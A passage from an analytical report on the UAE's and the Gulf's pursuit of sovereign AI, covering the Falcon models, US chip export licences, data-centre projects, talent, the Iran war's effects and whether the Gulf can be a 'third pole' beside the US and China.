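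Amazon could have refused to rent out the chips used to train Falcon 180B, but it could not withdraw the finished model. Perrigo reports that training cost several million dollars, a small sum for Abu Dhabi. So in 2023 a rich government could rent enough computing power to come close to the leading laboratories. A model on the scale of Grok 4 needs far more chips, which the UAE can't easily get without American permission.

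### Chip licences and new data centres

Counterpoint found that 92% of sovereign language models use Nvidia chips, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026). The US government requires a licence to export the most advanced of these chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Washington can't easily disable chips that G42 has already installed, but they become outdated within a few years, and G42 will need US permission to replace them.

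The UAE would still depend on foreign chips if it changed supplier. G42 ordered 27 computers from Cerebras in 2024, according to MarketsandMarkets' *Sovereign AI Chip Market*, but Cerebras is also American. Buying Chinese chips would free the UAE from American licences, but the country would then depend on Chinese suppliers and could lose access to Nvidia chips.

The largest project under way is Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American companies. It is part of a larger campus whose first 200-megawatt phase was due for completion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketsandMarkets. Stargate will bring a lot of computing power into the country, but the American tenants will decide how to use most of it. The UAE will control the land and the electricity supply, which gives it some influence over the tenants, but it won't be able to use OpenAI's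 chips at will to train the next Falcon model.

Aleria, a young company from an Abu Dhabi conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, offers something closer to national control. It agreed to a large purchase from Nvidia in March 2026, but reports differ on where the first chips will go. The National reported that Aleria would install 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000, while the UAE would receive early deliveries of a newer Nvidia system called Vera Rubin. *How the UAE's Aleria is partnering with Nvidia* (Essaid, 2026) described the deal as one for infrastructure in the UAE, beginning with thousands of Blackwell Ultra chips. The National's report may be more accurate, since it is more detailed and mentions Aleria's expansion in the United States.

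The chips' location affects who has power over them. Chips in the United States wouldn't need an export licence, but American courts and officials would have direct authority over them. Chips sent to Abu Dhabi would need a licence and would then be under Emirati law. In either place, 8,640 chips would be a major resource, able to repeat the training of Falcon 180B in about five days if each performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second and the software achieves 40% of that speed.

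Eric Leandri, Aleria's chief executive, told The National that sovereign AI requires the best chips in the world and that "everything is made in the UAE". These claims are hard to reconcile, because the chips come from an American company. Leandri makes a more modest and stronger argument that about 70% of what people do online, such as shopping or ordering food, needs no sovereignty, and that a country should concentrate on the other 30%, including health care, finance and government. The UAE could serve much of that 30% with far less computing power than it would need to train a leading model.

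### The effect of the 2026 Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran aimed thousands of missile and drone strikes at the UAE offices and data centres of companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to DW. That number seems high for those targets alone, and DW doesn't say how many strikes got through or how much computing capacity the country lost. DW also reports that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries and that the war raised doubts about the safety of undersea cables.

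The war exposed a drawback of Debbah's requirement that a country host its AI at home. Local hosting protects a government from a foreign company that cuts off its service, but it concentrates important systems within range of an enemy. The government can protect Falcon quite easily by keeping copies of the parameters in several countries. It can't do the same for a data centre, and replacing damaged chips would take money, open shipping routes and perhaps new American licences.

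Analysts who spoke to DW did not expect the UAE to give up its AI ambitions. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington said the political risk had changed but the country still had the energy, land and political will to build AI on a large scale. Sebastian Sons of CARPO, a German think tank, said serious damage would follow only if the conflict lasted a long time and the UAE failed to adapt. Both opinions date from June, and neither settles whether foreign companies will pay more to insure and defend their data centres there or build the next ones elsewhere.

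### Control without the best chips

A 2025 commentary in Fortune argued that computing power and flagship models matter less than they seem to, and that strategic leverage comes from owning the infrastructure that links data to practical use, including expert data, security and open-source engineering tools. Debbah similarly said on the Convo AI World Podcast that the future lies less in building models than in building the networks that connect them. He told Annahar that the winners will be those who control the systems that coordinate AI agents.

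The UAE is well placed to decide which models its public services use and to replace one with another. It regulates its own telecoms operators and runs the apps residents use to deal with the government, and no foreign supplier can take either away. But if the best models are all foreign, the government has to choose among foreign suppliers or accept a weaker model of its own.

### Whether recruited talent counts as owned

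A small international team built Falcon. Perrigo put it at 25 computer scientists, and Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, was proud of the number, saying "with 25 people, we did that." The team belonged to a larger organisation. Debbah's website, *Prof. Mérouane Debbah*, says the AI centre he founded at TII had more than 80 people in 2023, and that the institute aimed to bring together leading talent from across the world.

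Debbah counts recruitment among the country's successes. On the podcast he said people don't realise how much has changed since the UAE appointed its AI minister in 2017, and he named "talent attraction" and infrastructure as the two main areas of change. He gave no figures and did not say how many of the new researchers were Emirati. Reliable counts of Emirati and foreign AI researchers are hard to find, a serious gap for a country that presents AI as a national capability.

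The available evidence suggests that the UAE recruits well but still has fairly few experts. According to a 2026 report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited by DW, Emirati salaries compete easily with those in Silicon Valley, but the country is not yet in the top tier for AI engineers. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that the region still relies on expatriates and foreign universities for advanced research and training.

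Recruits can also leave. Fortune (2024) reported in March that Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, who had carried out Falcon's main training, had founded Adaptive, an AI company based in Paris. Abu Dhabi had paid for the work that made their reputations, but they were soon using that experience at a French company. The UAE could not have kept their knowledge in the country for long through licences or contracts.

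TII continued the project after they left, producing Falcon-H1 under Hacid, who had studied in France and moved to the Gulf in 2014. Debbah also stayed in Abu Dhabi after leaving his post at TII. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, says the institute uses international teams but tries to pass their skills on locally, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. The fact that Falcon continued after its original engineers left is better evidence of this than her statement.

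American AI companies also depend heavily on immigrants, so foreign birth is a poor test of whether talent belongs to a country. But many immigrants to the United States can eventually become citizens, while the UAE grants citizenship to few foreigners and most need a renewable visa to stay, so they may leave more readily if there is a war or they get a better offer. The UAE controls the salaries, laboratories and terms of residence, and has shown that it can replace people who leave. It would be more secure if enough of the replacements were Emiratis or long-settled residents, but the published evidence doesn't show how close it is to that.

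## The Gulf as a third pole beside the United States and China

To count as a third pole in AI, the Gulf would need systems close to the best in the world. It would also need the freedom to work with the United States, China or anyone else without asking permission, and technology that other countries chose to build on.

A country can do well in lesser roles that can look like that of a third pole but don't require it to lead others. A regional hub hosts data centres for its neighbours, whoever owns the technology inside them. A go-between does business with both powers and profits from their distrust of each other. A junior ally gets advanced technology from one power and accepts its rules in return.

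### Who uses the phrase

The clearest use of the term is in *Falcon LLM Series*, where Envisioning, a technology research institute, says that Falcon makes the UAE "a credible third pole" between closed American models and China's domestic ones. The claim is only about the UAE and relies on Falcon 3, which TII released in December 2024. Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have since spread far beyond China, leaving a much smaller gap for Falcon to fill.

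Other writers use similar words for a weaker role, in which the Gulf is a computing hub and an American ally rather than a separate pole. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) argues that the Gulf could become a "third major global node of compute capacity", but expects this node to be aligned with American companies and to help the United States outdo China.

Some of the boldest claims about AI in the Gulf rest on plans. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) reported a ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, that put both countries ahead of China and credited the UAE with more than 188,000 AI chips. Five months later, INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, described an initial quantity of tens of thousands of chips for each country and a goal of hundreds of thousands in the coming years. TRG had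 probably counted chips that the UAE did not yet have.

On capability, then, the Gulf is not a third pole today, since its best models are well behind the American and Chinese leaders.

### What Debbah says instead

No interview or talk in English, French or Arabic can be found in which Debbah calls the Gulf or the UAE a third pole. A likely occasion for such a remark was a June 2024 online session at the business school INSEAD, where he appeared with the acting head of VentureOne. In its announcement, *Open Source AI, Ecosystems & National Adaptation* (2024), INSEAD promised an explanation of how powerful AI can come from outside the "usual centers of technological innovations". Those are the organisers' words, and no recording or transcript of the session can be found.

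On the podcast Convo AI World, Debbah came closest to describing the Gulf as a third pole when he said that Falcon's first place among open models in 2023 showed what the Middle East could do. His claim was about the region's ability rather than its power. The ranking left out closed models such as GPT-4, so it did not show that the region had caught up with the leaders.

Debbah wants AI agents to communicate across rival blocs. He expects people's assistants to deal directly with one another, and he wants an agent built on Falcon to be able to talk to one built on China's DeepSeek. To reduce network traffic, one agent might send a written description of a picture, and the other would recreate the picture. This works only if both models interpret the description the same way, so engineers would have to agree on a worldwide standard. He asked why the standard's language should be English rather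 than Chinese or Russian.

Under such a standard, a small country could run its own model and still reach everyone else's users. It wouldn't need to lead in AI or join an American or Chinese system. But standards need political agreement as well as engineering, and governments that distrust each other's AI may not want their agents to exchange messages. Debbah said mobile standards take about ten years to develop and expects 6G around 2030.

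Debbah told Annahar that the winners will control orchestration layers, the software that coordinates agents. He named telecoms operators, cloud providers and sovereign platforms as candidates. The Gulf has operators and sovereign platforms, but the largest cloud providers are American, so this forecast doesn't clearly favour the region. He also suggested that the next breakthroughs may come from new designs inspired by biology and advanced mathematics, where he sees an opening for the Arab world. If he is right, the Gulf's shortage of chips would matter less, but he gave no example of such a design from an Arab laboratory.

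### Free models as a source of influence

Emirati officials make a more direct case that giving models away brings influence. A government that can't afford to train a model may not want to pay an American company indefinitely or rely on a Chinese one. If it adapts Falcon, its engineers learn to use Emirati technology, and the government has a reason to turn to Abu Dhabi for the next version, for training or for data centres.

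Hacid, TII's head of AI research, told Worldcrunch that Falcon protects the UAE from dependence on foreign algorithms and that the next aim is to spread it throughout the region. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, he called openness a "strategic differentiator" and access to AI a right. At a TII summit in November 2024, he said the institute's open models made the country "an explicit hub" for open-source AI (The National, 2024). Al Bannai, whose council pays for Falcon, has said "we were not on the map" before Falcon's release.

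Falcon brought the UAE attention, but winning followers is harder, and its permissive licence makes it easy for users to switch to another model. Peter Pugh-Jones of the software company Confluent told Rest of World that support for an open project can shift quickly when something better appears. Stricter terms would give TII more control but make Falcon less attractive to governments trying to avoid dependence. Hacid said that TII keeps the right to change the terms if safety problems arise, and a cautious ministry might see that as giving another foreign supplier a veto.

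### Evidence of use abroad

Hacid said that schools, governments and businesses in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America had shown strong interest in Falcon, but Rest of World named none that had adopted it. Worldcrunch reported plans for versions in Hindi, Urdu, Farsi and Swahili. Reports of interest and plans are weak evidence of influence, particularly when they come from the developer.

The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave a similar account at a World Economic Forum (2024) meeting in New York. He said the UAE was adapting Falcon for governments that could not build their own models, though he did not name any of these governments. He said the UAE had also produced and exported a Hindi model called Nanda and built a data centre in Kenya. G42 and Microsoft had announced a Kenyan project only four months earlier, so he was probably describing work that had barely begun.

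On the same panel, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that many countries in the Global South had adopted Meta's open models. LeCun also had a commercial interest in making his case, but he cited a partnership with the Indian government and a medical assistant in Senegal that runs on open models and has to work in Wolof.

Even in the UAE, adoption of Falcon was slow at first. Worldcrunch reported in early 2025 that ministries and public companies had been ordered to use it but seemed stuck at the experimental stage. M42, an Abu Dhabi health company that sequences Emiratis' genomes, was using Falcon only to improve medical records. Falcon has since become part of Abu Dhabi's government services app.

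The evidence of foreign demand for Emirati infrastructure is better. Essaid reports in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* that Leandri, Aleria's chief executive, said about 60% of the company's customers were outside the UAE and that its technology was in use in places including Kazakhstan, South Africa and Latin America. These are the company's own claims about its sales, and much of what it sells depends on Nvidia's chips.

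China is competing for the same countries. Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) reports that China was trying to expand its AI presence in Egypt when President Xi Jinping visited in September 2026. Egypt is the most populous Arab country, so an Arab AI leader would very much want it as a follower. Chinese open models are also free to download, and several are stronger than Falcon. Even Debbah's group and MBZUAI have built on Alibaba's Qwen. Falcon can hardly be the centre of a third system while other research groups in the same city prefer a Chinese model.

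### G42's break with China

G42's experience shows how much freedom the UAE has to choose its partners. In 2023 the company wanted Nvidia's newest chips, but American intelligence officials feared that the technology would reach China. Worldcrunch reports that the officials considered G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, too close to Beijing, and that Emirati data centres were full of components from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. In January 2024, members of the US Congress called for trade restrictions on G42.

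G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Chinese equipment. The director of one of its data centres told Worldcrunch that staff cleared it from the building in a few days, including server parts, surveillance cameras, door locks and even their own phones. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company that April. Republican senators still asked for a new investigation into its links with China.

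G42 could choose only between American chips and Chinese partners, and it chose the chips. It could probably reverse that decision only by giving up the chips, on which its business now depends. Although Debbah had worked for Huawei, he does not appear to have commented publicly on the episode.

China remains present in the Gulf despite the break. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks in the region, and much of this equipment is still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Software is also less restricted than hardware. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that G42 helped MBZUAI launch K2 Think, which is based on a Chinese model, with no evident contractual barrier. So the American limits are strictest on advanced chips and the data centres that hold them.

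American conditions on the chips also restrict whom Gulf data centres can serve, according to *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, an October 2026 analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. A third pole would have trouble building a following of its own if it needed another country's approval for its customers.

### From hedging to "all in"

Observers used to describe the UAE as uncommitted. In January 2025, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated it as a "swing state" hedging between the United States and China. Schwartz (2025), in *'Boil the ocean' vs. 'fry the fish'*, still called its position neutral that May.

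Emirati officials now reject that description. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," the ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026, according to Essaid. In July the embassy's commercial attaché, Almheiri, wrote that the UAE was "all in on the United States" in AI. His article, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026), describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. In November the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is part of the initiative. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration sets out a common understanding of which technologies need protection and proposes five working groups.

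The UAE has kept some alternatives. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in France's Mistral as well as OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince met Xi in Beijing in April 2026. An Atlantic Council essay defends Gulf dealings with both powers as a form of non-alignment, comparing them to the policy of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister early in the Cold War. This is a fair defence of hedging, but it is awkward for the UAE because its ambassador says the country doesn't hedge.

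The Emirati reply is that a country can keep its sovereignty in a close partnership. Hacid says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* that sovereign AI and collaboration are "not opposing paths", because a state can control its own data and models while sharing research and computing power with others. The political analyst Obaid AlZaabi says the UAE is acquiring "equity" in the American system. He also says, in Plagmeijer's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground*, that Washington demanded exclusivity and that "the UAE had to pick".

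Hacid's reply works for sovereignty as Debbah defines it, since Debbah doesn't require isolation either. A ministry can run Falcon on its own files whatever the UAE has promised Washington. But the reply doesn't show that the Gulf is a third pole, which would have to be able to act without its partner. Shares in OpenAI may bring profits and some access, but the US government issues the chip licences, and OpenAI's investors have no vote on them. AlZaabi himself describes the UAE as a future hub for American AI, which is a more accurate name for what it is building than "third pole".

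### One Gulf or several

The Gulf has no common AI programme that could form a pole. Saudi Arabia has its own national AI company, Humain, and an Arabic model, ALLaM. Qatar has launched Qai, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has described its chatbot as "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent", which expresses national rather than regional pride. AI in Arabia (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants to become the third-largest AI player after the United States and China, a position some observers give to the UAE.

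Competition may have made each country move faster, but it also divides a small supply of researchers and Arabic data. Izaan Allugundu of the consultancy Deloitte told the journalist Lesley Meall that uncoordinated projects could waste resources on duplicate platforms, and that smaller Gulf economies may fall behind without shared infrastructure. The Middle East Institute recommends that each country build its own computing capacity quickly and connect it with its neighbours' later. Connecting data centres would be easier than coordinating on models, which would require each government to accept that a neighbour's model might become the regional standard.

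The Gulf states don't always take the same diplomatic steps either. Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Saudi Arabia is not among the signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain works with Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google, so the country's absence from the list doesn't mean it has sided with China.

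### Rival claims from Europe and India

Europe has a stronger claim than the Gulf in some respects. It has a much larger market, more researchers and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that every leading chipmaker needs. But it has less cheap energy and less state money ready to spend, and it also relies heavily on American chips and cloud companies.

The Gulf and Europe are becoming partners as well as rivals. According to AGSI, MGX, Mistral and France's public investment bank plan to expand a group of French data centres to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. The UAE has also announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of new data centres. European companies could in turn rent computing power in the Gulf without raising the same American fears as Chinese companies. Emirati money may therefore do more to strengthen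 a European alternative to the United States and China than to create a Gulf one.

India's advantage is its size. An Indian model could have more users at home than the Gulf has residents, and India trains far more engineers than the Gulf does. Debbah thinks India was late to build language models, but a late start matters less to a country with so many potential users. India has also worked with Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists India among the signatories in San Francisco, alongside the UAE.
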